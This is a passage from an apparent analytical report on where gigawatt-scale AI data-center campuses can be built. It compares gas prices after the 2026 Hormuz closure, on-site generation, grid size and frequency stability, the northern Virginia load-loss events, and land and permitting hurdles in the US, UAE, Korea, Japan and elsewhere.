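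Even if the UAE builds all 5 GW, Stargate UAE could be its only gigawatt site under the revised plan, with the other 4 GW spread among smaller ones. The UAE would still be a major center of AI computing, but without the single giant campus that set its original plan apart.

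## Does fuel supply explain the pattern?

In October 2026, gas in the United States cost about a tenth as much as gas in Europe or East Asia. Cheap gas lowers running costs, but this price gap explains little about where the campuses now operating were built, because developers chose those sites before the Iran war, when the gap was much smaller. Pipeline access is a better explanation, because it lets a developer build its own gas power plant instead of waiting for the grid. Still, cheap, plentiful energy hasn't been enough to bring a gigawatt campus to Qatar, Norway, Iceland or Quebec.

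### What a gigawatt of gas costs

Traders price gas per million British thermal units (MMBtu), a measure of heat. One megawatt-hour of electricity equals 3.41 MMBtu. A simple-cycle turbine, the open-cycle type used at Al Dhafra, converts about 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity, so it needs about 8.5 MMBtu per megawatt-hour. For a plant that supplies 1 GW all year:

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 8.5 MMBtu per megawatt-hour ≈ 75 million MMBtu

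A recent supply contract implies almost the same rate. Holbrook and colleagues report that the pipeline company Energy Transfer agreed to deliver 150 million cubic feet of gas a day to the Nexus Hubbard campus, enough to run about 750 MW of gas engines. That is roughly 8.6 MMBtu per megawatt-hour.

| Market | Price before the war | Price on 19 October 2026 | Yearly gas before the war | Yearly gas at October prices |
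|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about $3 | $3.06 | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Europe | about $11 | $28.91 | $0.8 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Japan and South Korea | about $10 | $30.01 | $0.8 billion | $2.3 billion |

The October prices come from Marcellus Drilling News' *World Pays $29 for Natgas, Henry Hub $3, Appalachia $1. Here's Why* (2026). The earlier prices are estimates. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) reported in *International LNG prices rise amid Strait of Hormuz closure* (2026) that Europe's late-April price of $14.80 was 35% above its prewar level. For Asia, 凤凰网 said in *亚洲气价创近四年新高，油轮再遭枪击* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, that October's price was triple the prewar level. The earlier American price is the average for summer 2025.

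In the United States, an AI campus spends far more on chips than on gas. The Abilene campus cost about $31.2 billion for 1,180 MW of facility power. If 70% of that money went on IT equipment that lasts four years, the equipment costs about $4.6 billion a year for each gigawatt. Gas would add 5% to that annual cost at the American price and nearly half at October's European and Asian prices, which is too much for a developer to ignore.

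The Carnegie model can be used to compare this cost with the cost of a delay. Its figures for a doubled electricity price imply that each extra dollar of annual power costs lowers a site's value by about $6.70. Before the war, gas for a gigawatt plant would have cost $500–600 million a year more in Europe or Asia than in the United States. At the same ratio, that would lower the campus's value by $3.5–4 billion, slightly more than a six-month delay would. October's gap of about $2 billion a year would lower it by about $13 billion, more than twice as much as a one-year delay would, but only if prices stayed that high for the life of the campus.

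A developer who uses gas only until the grid connection arrives loses much less when gas prices rise. For such a plant, a doubled gas price causes a loss of $20 million, compared with the $168 million that Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculated for doubled turbine prices. If the loss from gas rose in proportion to October's European price, it would be about $170 million, roughly the cost of a three-month delay. A temporary gas plant in Europe could therefore be worthwhile at wartime prices if it let the site open more than three months early.

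Cheap fuel also makes it affordable to use less efficient equipment that arrives sooner. Holbrook and colleagues argue that AI companies should readily accept a 30% loss of efficiency for faster delivery. Such equipment burns about 43% more gas for the same output, which would cost a gigawatt campus an extra $100 million a year in the United States and over $900 million in Europe.

### What the war did to gas importers

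The Strait of Hormuz closed on 28 February 2026 and trapped most of Qatar's liquefied natural gas (LNG), gas cooled to a liquid for shipping. Qatar had supplied about a fifth of the world's LNG. The International Energy Agency's *Gas Market Report, Q3-2026* (2026) found that shipments had risen since the United States and Iran reached an interim peace agreement in June, but were still well below prewar levels. Damage to export plants in the region had also worsened the outlook for later years. In September, Goldman Sachs estimated that LNG exports from the Persian Gulf were at 15–25% of their prewar level, according to EconoTimes' *European Gas Futures Top €90 as Export Recovery Shapes Winter Price Outlook* (2026).

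Gas prices were still high at the start of winter. The European price was €88.19 per megawatt-hour on 4 November, or almost $29 per MMBtu (Petroni 2026, *EU Gas Market Braces for U.S. Moves*). The Asian price was about $28 at the beginning of December (Prior 2026, *Japan Set To Reclaim Title Of World's Top LNG Importer*).

American gas became slightly cheaper over the same period. The price at Henry Hub in Louisiana, the national benchmark, averaged $2.93 from June to August, 6% less than a year earlier, according to Enerdata's *US Henry Hub gas prices declined by 6% despite record summer heat* (2026). The EIA expected an average of $2.87 for the winter, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Natural Gas Contract Rises 3.13% After EIA Forecast Cut* (2026). American companies can ship overseas only as much gas as their terminals can liquefy, so they have to sell the rest in North America.

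Importers responded in different ways. South Korea's energy minister said in October that the country would rely more on coal and nuclear power to get through the winter. Japan kept buying LNG. Because Chinese companies cut their purchases, Prior expects Japan to overtake China as the largest importer in 2026. Europe entered the heating season with record-low stocks and was outbidding Asia for American cargoes, according to gCaptain's *US LNG Flowing to Europe as Premium Over Asia at Four-Year High* (2026).

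A gigawatt gas plant in Japan would need about 1.4 million tonnes of LNG a year, or roughly 20 tanker loads. Utilities with long-term contracts often pay less than the benchmark price, but a new data center would need additional gas and would have to compete for it with the companies that heat and light homes. The war has made on-site gas much less attractive in Japan and Korea than it was in 2025, but it can't explain why neither country had started a gigawatt campus before it began.

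### Power plants on the customer's side of the meter

Holbrook and colleagues distinguish four ways to combine the grid with on-site generation, also called behind-the-meter power.

| Arrangement | Normal source of power | Role of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-supplied | The grid | Supplies the whole site; on-site generators are for backup |
| Grid-parallel | The grid and the site's own plant | Supplies part or all of the load |
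| Export-only | The site's own plant | Takes surplus power and helps keep the frequency steady |
| Off-grid | The site's own plant | None |

A grid-parallel site can have a much smaller grid connection than its full load would require. Suppose a 1,000 MW data center has a 1,200 MW plant and permission to import 250 MW from the grid. At full load, at least 750 MW must come from the plant or from batteries. If the plant fails, the data center has to shed 750 MW, but the utility has to supply only a quarter of the site's full load.

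Many developers plan to run on their own power plant until they get a grid connection, then keep the plant as backup, as xAI did at its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1. Others stay on their own power and use the grid as backup. Without the grid, some of these sites expect to run 99% to 99.9% of the time, and a connection would cut their downtime by about nine-tenths.

By September 2026, SemiAnalysis had counted 75 GW of firm orders for on-site generating equipment for AI, including about 20 GW from the second quarter. Microsoft had signed for more than 5 GW since January. Google, which had long been reluctant to use on-site gas, was installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines at one campus.

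The count leaves out projects that companies have announced but not ordered equipment for. However, a firm order doesn't guarantee a data center. Holbrook and colleagues describe speculators who pay deposits on turbines without having a site, and a resale market in equipment from failed projects. They expected on-site power to supply only about 3 GW of American IT capacity by the end of 2026.

### Where on-site projects get stuck

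Holbrook and colleagues list six hurdles: financing, permits, fuel, equipment, labor and electrical stability. Financing comes first because each party is waiting for another. Lenders want a long contract with a reliable customer, and customers want a credible schedule before they sign. The developer can't offer that schedule without paying deposits on equipment, which requires money from lenders. Companies such as VoltaGrid have grown by handling these problems for customers. They sell power under long-term contracts and can truck in compressed gas until a pipeline is ready.

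A developer with a pipeline near the site still needs a firm contract for a set daily amount of gas, because pipeline companies can cut off customers without one when demand is high. Nexus Hubbard has applied for a permit to run 5,230 MW of generators, about seven times what its contracted gas could fuel.

New pipelines take much longer in some states than in others. Texas requires approval from only one state regulator for a pipeline within its borders. Some data center developers build their own, as Crusoe applied to do in Abilene. In Louisiana, a 13-mile pipeline for the power plants that will serve Meta's Hyperion campus should take 19 months from the federal application to the first delivery of gas.

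Project Jupiter, the Stargate campus in New Mexico, was still waiting for its gas pipeline in September. The pipeline company, Transwestern, had promised service by 15 August but didn't have an approved route by then, and moved the date to February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and enough for the full 2.45 GW power plant in mid-2028. The developer had already replaced its planned turbines with fuel cells because of problems with air permits.

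Equipment is the hurdle other countries share most directly. The main makers of large gas turbines sell worldwide, so a British or Korean developer who starts today must wait behind American data centers and utilities in a queue that now extends past 2030. Piston engines are easier to get because utilities buy fewer of them. The Stargate campus in Shackelford County uses more than 500, each producing 4.25 MW. The number of manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centers rose from 12 to 22 in a year. One of them, INNIO, plans to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030.

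Labor is also short. SemiAnalysis estimates that the American data center industry will lack 288,000 workers in 2027. Engine power plants need many electricians, so they compete for staff with the data centers next door.

The last problem is keeping an isolated site stable. When thousands of chips start and stop calculating together, power use changes sharply. At Colossus 1 it swung by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which can wear out a turbine's shaft, so xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to smooth the load. Relying on batteries alone creates another problem, because ordinary circuit breakers may not respond to a short circuit. Engines and turbines produce five to ten times their normal current during a short circuit, which trips the breakers, but batteries, solar panels and fuel cells produce at most about twice their normal current.

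Reliability is one reason gas is hard to replace on an off-grid site. Crusoe and Redwood Materials run a small data center in Nevada on solar power and used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported that the data center was available 99.2% of the time over seven months. At that rate it would be down for 70 hours a year, compared with about six hours for the average American grid.

### Will power stop the American build-out?

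The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* that electricity is the tightest limit on American AI computing. The country added 172 GW of generating capacity between 2010 and about the end of 2024, but most of that growth disappears when plants are rated by the capacity likely to be available at peak demand. PJM, the largest American grid operator, counts 84% of a coal plant's capacity, 34% of a wind farm's and 13% of a solar farm's. Replacing coal plants with solar farms can therefore reduce the capacity likely to be available at peak demand even as the grid's official capacity grows.

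CSIS concludes that the United States has almost no spare generating capacity, so each new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of reliable supply. It cites a SemiAnalysis forecast of over 80 GW of new data centers by 2030. Official data showed nearly 30 GW of new gas plants by then, and a broader survey found that more than 70 GW was possible. PJM counts 78% of a gas plant's capacity toward meeting peak demand. At that rate, the new plants would provide about 23 to 55 GW at peak.

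Epoch AI takes the opposite view. A December 2025 essay in its collection *AI energy use* argues that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. In an April 2026 essay in the same collection, Josh You judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the build-out, though it could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

The evidence since then favors Epoch AI so far. Three American campuses passed a gigawatt in 2026. Developers also ordered tens of gigawatts of engines and fuel cells, which the CSIS analysis, with data only up to January 2025, barely considered. CSIS was right about turbines, however. It described order books stretching past 2028, and the wait has since grown by about two years. SemiAnalysis expects the American grid to run out of spare capacity in 2028, so on-site equipment would have to supply much more of the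 growth after that.

The two sides have little to argue about on fuel. CSIS calls access to gas at reasonable prices a "nonissue" in the United States and considers the time needed to get power far more important than its price. If American developers can't get enough power quickly, though, we would expect them to look abroad for places with spare energy.

### Qatar, Norway, Iceland and Quebec

Qatar is the hardest case for the cost argument to explain. It has some of the world's largest gas reserves and a rich government, yet its known AI projects are small. Latitude Media's *The Middle East is embracing AI* reported in June 2025 that Qatar had set aside $2.5 billion for AI projects at home, which would pay for about 95 MW at Abilene's cost per megawatt. Its sovereign wealth fund planned to invest far more in the United States, $500 billion over ten years, mostly in AI and data centers.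 The war has since left Qatar with gas it can't export, but has also made it a riskier place to put chips.

Norway attracted a major AI company and then lost it. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a campus near Narvik with the data center company Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* describes a 230 MW site with 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026 and room for another 290 MW. OpenAI chose Narvik for its hydropower, low energy costs and cool climate.

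OpenAI never signed a contract for the capacity. In April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent it instead, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft had already committed $6.2 billion to the same campus. The new deal covers just over 30,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips from 2027, which ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* describes as far from the original plan. An energy shortage doesn't seem to have caused the change, since another large customer, Microsoft, took the site, much as it took over the expansion in Abilene.

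The conditions that keep Narvik's electricity prices low also limit how large a campus there can be. ITPro's *OpenAI is teaming up with Nscale and Aker* attributes the low prices to plentiful hydropower, low local demand and limited transmission capacity. Prices stay low partly because the lines can't carry the surplus to buyers who would pay more. A large enough campus would use up that surplus, and the same weak lines would make it hard to bring in more. Even with the planned expansion, the site would have only 520 MW.

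Iceland gets nearly all its electricity from hydropower and geothermal heat, but it produces too little electricity for a gigawatt-scale campus. It generates about 20 terawatt-hours a year. A campus drawing a gigawatt around the clock would need more than 40% of that, and aluminum smelters already use well over half.

Quebec has a much larger hydropower system, with roughly 37 GW of capacity. However, most homes there heat with electricity, so little of that capacity is spare on the coldest days. A 2023 law also lets the provincial government decide which new customers of 5 MW or more get power, and data centers have to compete with factories for that power.

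In all three northern cases, the developer depends on the grid for cheap energy. A company can install a few hundred gas engines on its own land, but it can't quickly build a hydroelectric dam there. Low energy prices are therefore a poor guide to where a gigawatt campus can open soon. In Qatar, a developer could presumably burn gas on site, but the country lacks a customer that wants a gigawatt there.

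### What the largest campuses run on

Of the three campuses above a gigawatt, only Colossus 2 was built around its own gas supply. Its power plant, just over the state line in Mississippi, has approval for 41 turbines totaling 1.2 GW. Few other countries could have supplied the gas, pipelines and turbines for such a plant so quickly. The speed argument therefore explains Colossus 2 well, and will explain more of the American lead as off-grid campuses such as Shackelford County open.

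Fuel supply explains much less about New Carlisle and Abilene, which depend mainly on the grid. Both needed a grid that could deliver about a gigawatt to one site.

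## Does grid size explain it?

South Korea's grid is slightly larger than the Texas grid that serves Abilene. Yet South Korea had no major AI computing site publicly known to be operating by June 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. A grid's total size rules out a gigawatt campus only in small countries such as Ireland. In larger countries, the obstacle is more often the lack of a single point on the grid where a gigawatt is available.

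### A gigawatt as a share of each grid

Engineers size a grid for its peak demand, the highest load it has to meet. The table's last column lists other areas whose generators turn in step with the country's own and so share the effects of a sudden fault.

| Grid | Peak demand | Share taken by 1 GW | Synchronized with |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, lower 48 states | 759 GW (July 2025) | 0.1% | Three separate grids, parts of Canada |
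| Japan | about 160 GW | 0.6% | None; runs at two frequencies |
| France | 102 GW (2012), under 95 GW in most recent winters | about 1.1% | Continental Europe |
| South Korea | 97 GW (August 2024) | 1.0% | None |
| Texas (ERCOT) | 91.1 GW (July 2026) | 1.1% | None |
| Britain | about 47 GW | 2.1% | None |
| UAE | about 30 GW | 3.3% | Several Gulf neighbors |
| Ireland | 6 GW (January 2025) | 17% | Northern Ireland |

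The Texas record comes from Mey (2026), *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record*, and the American total comes from EIA's *U.S. electricity peak demand set new records twice in July*. The figures for other countries are rounded, and the UAE's is the least certain because several emirates have their own utilities.

A gigawatt is a small addition to most of these grids. Record demand in Texas rose by 5.6 GW in three years, so a one-gigawatt campus equals about six months of recent growth. Amazon's New Carlisle campus is on the PJM grid, where demand reached an estimated record of 168.2 GW in July 2026 (Micek, 2026). At full load, the campus would use about 0.7% of that.

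### Spare capacity and its location

Spare capacity is the supply left over when demand is highest. Texas had plenty in the summer of 2026. Rosenthal and Hast (2026) report in *Texas Grid Predicts Record Demand as Heat Rises, Wind Power Sags* that the grid met its July record with more than 20 GW in reserve. In *By the Numbers*, Wamsted and Feaster (2026) credit new solar farms and batteries for the low prices that summer. Solar capacity in Texas had nearly doubled since 2023, to 41 GW, and battery capacity had quadrupled to almost 22 GW.

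Data centers can't count on all of that reserve. At 6 p.m. on the record day, solar farms supplied 28.7 GW, almost a third of demand. Two hours later, batteries were supplying 11.4 GW, much of the evening load, but batteries run down within hours and a campus runs all night. Spare capacity is also more likely to run short on a cold, still night in January than on a sunny afternoon in July.

A grid with 20 GW to spare may still be unable to deliver 1 GW to a particular town. A 345-kilovolt circuit carries very roughly a gigawatt, and operators must be able to lose any one circuit without overloading the rest. A gigawatt campus therefore needs several strong lines in the same place. Texas has made this requirement stricter. Projects that applied from June 2025 can't use a layout in which a single failure cuts off more than 1,000 MW, as Huang (2026) explains in *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance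 Criteria for Loss of Load*. A new campus the size of the one in Abilene would need at least two independent connections.

### Why one large load is hard on a small grid

A grid stores almost no electricity, so generation has to match demand from second to second. In the first moments after a fault, the only buffer is the energy of heavy turbines and generators already spinning. If a power plant fails, the remaining machines give up some of that energy and slow down, and the grid's frequency falls. If a large customer disconnects, the surplus power speeds the machines up and the frequency rises. The initial speed of the change is:

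rate of change of frequency = lost power × nominal frequency ÷ (2 × stored rotational energy)

The 2 is there because rotational energy depends on the square of speed, so a 1% change in speed changes the energy by about 2%. Engineers measure the stored energy, which they call inertia, in gigawatt-seconds (GW·s). ERCOT's *Inertia* (2018), a paper that the operator last revised in December 2024, sets the minimum for Texas at 100 GW·s. If a gigawatt campus disconnected at that level:

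1,000 MW × 60 Hz ÷ (2 × 100,000 MW·s) = 0.30 Hz per second

| Grid | Minimum stored energy | Initial rate after losing 1 GW of load | Operator's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 100 GW·s | 0.30 Hz per second | 3,200 MW of load lost at once |
| Britain | 120 GW·s | 0.21 Hz per second | 0.5 Hz per second |
| Ireland and Northern Ireland | 23 GW·s | 1.09 Hz per second | 1 Hz per second |

The British and Irish minimums change as operators gain experience with wind and solar power. Britain's operator lowered its minimum from 140 to 120 GW·s in 2024 and has looked at going lower. At 100 GW·s, the British rate would be 0.25 Hz per second, half the limit.

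Ireland is the only one of the three where a single gigawatt campus would exceed the limit. The largest sudden loss the Irish grid can take can fall to about 920 MW. A larger loss may cause protective equipment to start disconnecting generators, which can turn one fault into several. The operator could keep more power plants running to add stored energy, but their owners would expect payment. Irish data centers used about a fifth of the country's electricity in 2024, an average of roughly 0.8 GW spread across many sites.

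Larger grids already cope with losses of this size, because operators plan for the sudden failure of their largest single source of power. The newest reactors in South Korea and the UAE produce about 1.4 GW each, and France's largest produces about 1.6 GW. Britain plans for a loss of up to 1.8 GW. Ireland's largest single source is only about 0.5 GW.

Texas plans for the loss of its two largest generating units together, 2,805 MW in all. The formula gives a frequency drop of 0.84 Hz per second at the minimum level of stored energy. The frequency would probably fall faster, because the grid would also lose the rotating mass of the failed units. If they are nuclear units storing about 12 GW·s between them, the rate is 0.96 Hz per second. At that rate, the frequency would take 0.42 seconds to fall from 59.7 Hz, where the fastest reserves start to respond, to 59.3 Hz, where ERCOT begins cutting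 off customers. Those reserves need 0.416 seconds, which is how ERCOT arrived at its minimum. When a campus disconnects, the grid loses no generators, so the same number of megawatts changes the frequency slightly more slowly.

Wind farms, solar panels and batteries add none of this rotating energy. The lowest level ERCOT had recorded by late 2024 was 109 GW·s, on a night in March 2021 when those sources supplied 65% of demand. The yearly minimum had risen to 130 GW·s by 2024, partly because demand on quiet nights had grown and kept more conventional plants running. Steady demand from data centers may therefore help stabilize a grid, provided the data centers stay connected.

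### When Virginia's data centers disconnected

On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data center load in northern Virginia dropped off the grid within moments, although power had not failed at the data centers. Grid operators had not anticipated the loss. The *Incident Review* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for American grids, traces it to a fault on a 230-kilovolt line.

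After a fault, automatic switches reconnect the line in case the problem has cleared, and each failed attempt causes another brief dip in voltage. Data centers have batteries that take over during a dip. Some control systems also count the dips and switch the building to its diesel generators after a set number within a short time. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* reports that about 1,260 MW dropped off the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours.

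Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counts around 60 separate loads of 2 to 85 MW, so no single campus was responsible. Ten 100 MW sites can therefore cause the same trouble as one gigawatt campus if they are close enough for one fault to lower the voltage at all of them.

A much larger disconnection followed on 22 July 2026. A conductor came loose from its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the fitting overheat. Data centers shed 2,970 MW of load in the first wave. This raised the voltage, which set off a second wave of 1,099 MW. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, the largest such event it has experienced. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said that data centers were "too sensitive" and were disconnecting too early.

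The eastern grid absorbed the loss easily. Its frequency rose only to 60.092 Hz, according to Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), and operators restored the balance within nine minutes. But the eastern grid is several times the size of the Texas grid, where a loss of 3,800 MW would exceed ERCOT's limit. In Britain, with stored energy at its minimum, the same loss would initially raise the frequency by about 0.8 Hz per second, well above the limit of 0.5.

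Grid size matters most here. Northern Virginia could build several gigawatts of data centers before anyone fixed how they respond to faults, because the surrounding grid was large enough for the problem to go unnoticed. On a smaller grid, the first serious fault might have caused blackouts.

### Rules for staying connected

Ride-through is the ability to stay connected to the grid during a brief disturbance. Texas was early to require it of large computing sites. Its rule took effect on 1 August 2026 and sets the voltage and frequency ranges within which data centers and crypto miners must stay connected. Some older facilities are exempt but may have to reduce their electricity use at times, according to ERCOT's *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026). A site that fails isn't fined immediately. According to Utility Dive, its owner has 90 days to report the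 cause after ERCOT asks for an investigation, and another 90 to plan a fix.

The exemptions leave a large risk. ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) identifies four groups of large customers that could each take more than 3,200 MW off the grid in one fault if they used all their approved power. All four were still below that level in June. ERCOT may have to limit the power use of any group that approaches it. Huang found that new transmission equipment would not solve the problem in most of the cases tested.

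National rules are further behind. In a May 2026 alert, NERC (2026) told grid companies to improve how they model, test and monitor computing loads, including AI training. In July, federal regulators ordered NERC to submit its first enforceable standards for these loads by the end of the year. The standards won't yet include minimum ride-through requirements, which PJM expects in 2027. Under its draft, NERC would register sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above.

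Countries without large AI campuses have an advantage because they can require ride-through before the first one connects. The technology isn't unusual, and grid operators went through much the same process with wind and solar farms, whose electronics also used to switch off during minor faults.

### Power swings during training

The rapid swings in power use that can wear out turbines on an isolated site also affect a public grid. Chips draw much less power while waiting for data from each other than while calculating, so a whole campus's demand can rise and fall with each training step.

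Suppose a gigawatt campus's power demand drops by 400 MW for 0.2 seconds at the end of each training step. With the grid's stored energy at its minimum, the frequency would rise by about 0.02 Hz in Texas and 0.09 Hz in Ireland. A single rise of either size isn't dangerous, but a training run repeats the drop millions of times. Large grids also have natural oscillations, often with periods of one to ten seconds. A five-second training step falls within that range, and drops in demand that match an oscillation's period can make it grow.

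Engineers can reduce the swings in several ways:

- Batteries, like those at Colossus 1, or capacitors can absorb the changes before they reach the grid.
- Chip settings can limit how quickly power rises and falls.
- Software can give waiting chips meaningless calculations, which keeps demand steady but wastes electricity.
- Training code can send data while the chips are still calculating, so that they pause less.

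Spreading a training run over several sites doesn't help if all of them pause at once. Methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo should avoid that because the sites don't wait for each other. A small grid makes these measures more urgent, but they cost little compared with the chips, so power swings are a poor explanation for why a country has no campus.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Texas make a useful comparison because their grids are about the same size and neither is synchronized with a neighbor. South Korea even has spare generating capacity, but much of it is in the wrong place.

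Greater Seoul uses roughly 40% of South Korea's electricity, while most large power plants are on the coasts. Some plants on the east coast have had to run below capacity because the lines toward Seoul were full. Local opposition has badly slowed efforts by the state utility, KEPCO, to build more lines. One 44 km line in South Chungcheong, southwest of Seoul, opened in April 2025, more than 12 years late. In 2024 the city of Hanam, on the edge of Seoul, refused permission for equipment at the end of a major new line from the east coast. A provincial appeals panel overruled the city that December, but the line was already years behind schedule.

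The government has responded by making it harder to build data centers near Seoul. Since June 2024, a customer that wants 10 MW (1% of the power for a one-gigawatt campus) or more has needed an assessment of its effect on the grid.

Developers have looked for sites further away. In 2025, SK Group and Amazon announced a 100 MW AI data center in Ulsan, an industrial city in the southeast where SK already had a gas-fired power plant. Investors have also proposed a 3 GW campus in Haenam, in the far southwest, where solar farms produce more power than the transmission lines can carry away. A campus there would use that surplus but need other supplies at night. The proposal shows where land and power are available, but it is weak evidence of what South Korea will build, because it is far larger than anything under construction in the country.

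Japan's total of 160 GW is misleading because its grid is split between a 50 Hz east and a 60 Hz west, and the converter stations between them can carry only about 2 GW. Most of the country's data centers are around Tokyo and Osaka. In Inzai, the main data center district outside Tokyo, developers have reported waits of up to ten years for large new connections.

Japan's government has been encouraging developers to build closer to power sources, and utilities have published maps of areas where large customers can connect sooner. The sites on offer include Tomakomai in Hokkaido, where SoftBank planned to start with 50 MW and grow beyond 300 MW. A developer has proposed 3.1 GW in Nanto, Toyama prefecture, with the first 400 MW due in late 2028.

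Hokkaido has land and good wind resources, but its grid is small. Peak demand is only about 5 GW, less than Ireland's, so a gigawatt campus would equal a fifth of it. The island's links to the main island carry direct current, so its generators don't turn in step with those in the rest of Japan. In September 2018 an earthquake knocked out a coal plant that was supplying about half of Hokkaido's electricity, and nearly the whole island lost power. A planned undersea cable would help, but it isn't due before the early 2030s.

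### The UAE's smaller grid

Grid size is not decisive. The UAE has a more advanced gigawatt project than Britain, France, Japan or South Korea, even though its grid is smaller than any of theirs. Its peak demand is less than two-thirds of Britain's and about a third of South Korea's.

Zanon puts the whole 5 GW campus at a quarter of current UAE demand, which is consistent with average demand of about 20 GW over the year. The campus would equal 17% of the summer peak of about 30 GW, or 20–23% if the 5 GW covers only IT power and cooling is extra. For Britain, the equivalent would be a campus of around 8 to 11 GW.

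The UAE can consider this because Abu Dhabi is building power plants and lines for the campus instead of looking for room on the existing grid. The emirate was already planning for rapid growth and expects its installed capacity to reach 50 GW (Rahman, 2026, *Abu Dhabi’s power demand to double by 2050 amid rapid economic expansion*). Because the grid has to expand anyway, Abu Dhabi can put new lines where the campus needs them.

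The first gigawatt is also within what the UAE's operators already handle, since each reactor at the Barakah nuclear plant is larger. The full 5 GW campus would be harder to manage. If a fault disconnected all of it at once, the frequency on a grid with Britain's minimum stored energy would rise by about 1 Hz per second. UAE demand is much lower in winter, when there is little air conditioning, so fewer turbines are running. Officials are considering dispersing the later phases because of Iranian missiles. This would also make a fault easier to manage if the new sites were far enough apart that one fault couldn't disconnect them all.

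Grid size therefore limits how much load can connect at one site. The limit is below a gigawatt in Ireland and Hokkaido, and probably between one and five gigawatts in the UAE unless its engineers take special measures. It is well above a gigawatt in Britain, France and South Korea. Britain's grid met peak demand of about 60 GW in 2010, some 13 GW more than today's peak, yet developers there still wait years for a connection.

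## Do land and permits explain it?

Land explains almost nothing about where gigawatt campuses go, because it costs little compared with the chips and most countries have enough of it. Permits matter more, especially in the United States, where a developer can choose the state most likely to approve a private power plant quickly. In Britain, large projects tend to wait longer for a grid connection than for planning consent. Government efforts to speed up both had not produced a large AI campus by December 2026.

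### How much land a gigawatt needs

The original Abilene campus fits about 1.2 GW of facility power on 1,100 acres, and Lancium and Crusoe plan a gigawatt on only 270 acres in Childress County. A private power plant needs little extra land. The gas plant for Colossus 2 will produce 1.2 GW on a 114-acre site, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*.

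Developers can afford to overpay for land. At $1 million an acre, many times the price of farmland in Texas or England, 1,100 acres would cost $1.1 billion. That is 3.5% of what the Abilene campus cost and about a fifth of what a one-year delay costs in the scaled-up Carnegie figures.

A large plot with a single owner, a strong transmission line next to it and existing permission for industrial use is harder to find. Every additional owner can hold out for more money or refuse to sell, and a site the size of Abilene would span more than a hundred average Japanese farms. Pipelines have the same problem. Holbrook and colleagues note that the developer of a private gas line in Texas can't force anyone to sell, so if one landowner refuses, the line has to be rerouted. A new transmission line can also take far longer to complete than the data center it serves. In South Korea, a 44 km line was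 delayed by 12 years.

Former industrial sites often avoid these problems, so developers like them. Elon Musk's xAI put the Colossus 2 gas plant on land formerly owned by the utility Duke Energy. The 720 MW project in Northumberland, England, will use land at Cambois where the start-up Britishvolt had planned a battery factory.

### Who can refuse a campus

An American campus with its own gas plant needs roughly the following approvals. Developers usually pursue several at once.

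| Approval | Who can refuse it |
|---|---|
| Zoning, or annexation by a city | City council or county board |
| Air permit to build the power plant | State or county environmental agency |
| Siting approval for the plant, in some states | State siting board or utility regulator |
| Gas pipeline | State regulator, or federal regulators for an interstate pipeline company |
| Stormwater permit for construction | State environmental agency |
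| Building and electrical permits | City or county |
| Grid connection, if the site wants one | Utility and grid operator |
| Air operating permit, after the plant starts | State agency; the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can object |

Some places require fewer approvals. Texas counties, for example, have almost no power to zone land outside city limits, so a rural site there may need no zoning approval.

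The air permit is often the hardest to get for a gas-powered site. Regulators start from the plant's potential to emit, meaning the pollution it would release if it ran at full output all year. Most gas plants without a steam turbine face a full federal review if they could emit more than 250 tons a year of any one pollutant. The review involves air-quality modeling, strict pollution controls and at least 30 days of public comment. Regulators legally have a year to decide once the application is complete. A plant that could emit more than 100 tons a year also needs the separate operating permit.

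A gigawatt of gas power easily exceeds the higher limit. Holbrook and colleagues use an illustrative rate of 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, per kilowatt-hour:

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 kg per MWh = 876,000 kg ≈ 966 US tons

At that rate, a plant reaches 250 tons at about 259 MW. The limits are lower where the air already fails federal standards. In Dallas and Houston the limit is 25 tons, and a developer who exceeds it must also pay for larger cuts in pollution elsewhere in the area.

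### Choosing among states

Federal rules set these limits, but states apply them, and two neighboring states do so differently. Texas issued a permit for a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant 26 days after receiving the application, for a fee of $900. Fuel cells produce electricity without burning gas, so they emit far less nitrogen oxide than turbines. Holbrook and colleagues warn that such a permit doesn't prove that a project has a customer, money or fuel.

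In New Mexico, the developer of Project Jupiter, a Stargate campus, applied in November 2025 for two gas plants, each with an emissions cap just under the 250-ton threshold. One of them could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and the developer asked for a legal cap of 248.9. State officials decided they couldn't enforce a limit so close to the threshold. The developer lowered both caps to 245 tons, but the public sent in 7,155 comments and the state agreed to hold a hearing. In April 2026 the developer withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons a year. The New Mexico Supreme Court halted the new permit proceeding in August and refused on 1 September to let it resume.

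Permitting in the United States varies by state. It isn't fast everywhere, but a company that meets resistance in one state can build in another. A developer in a country with a single set of national rules doesn't have that option.

### The power plant across the border

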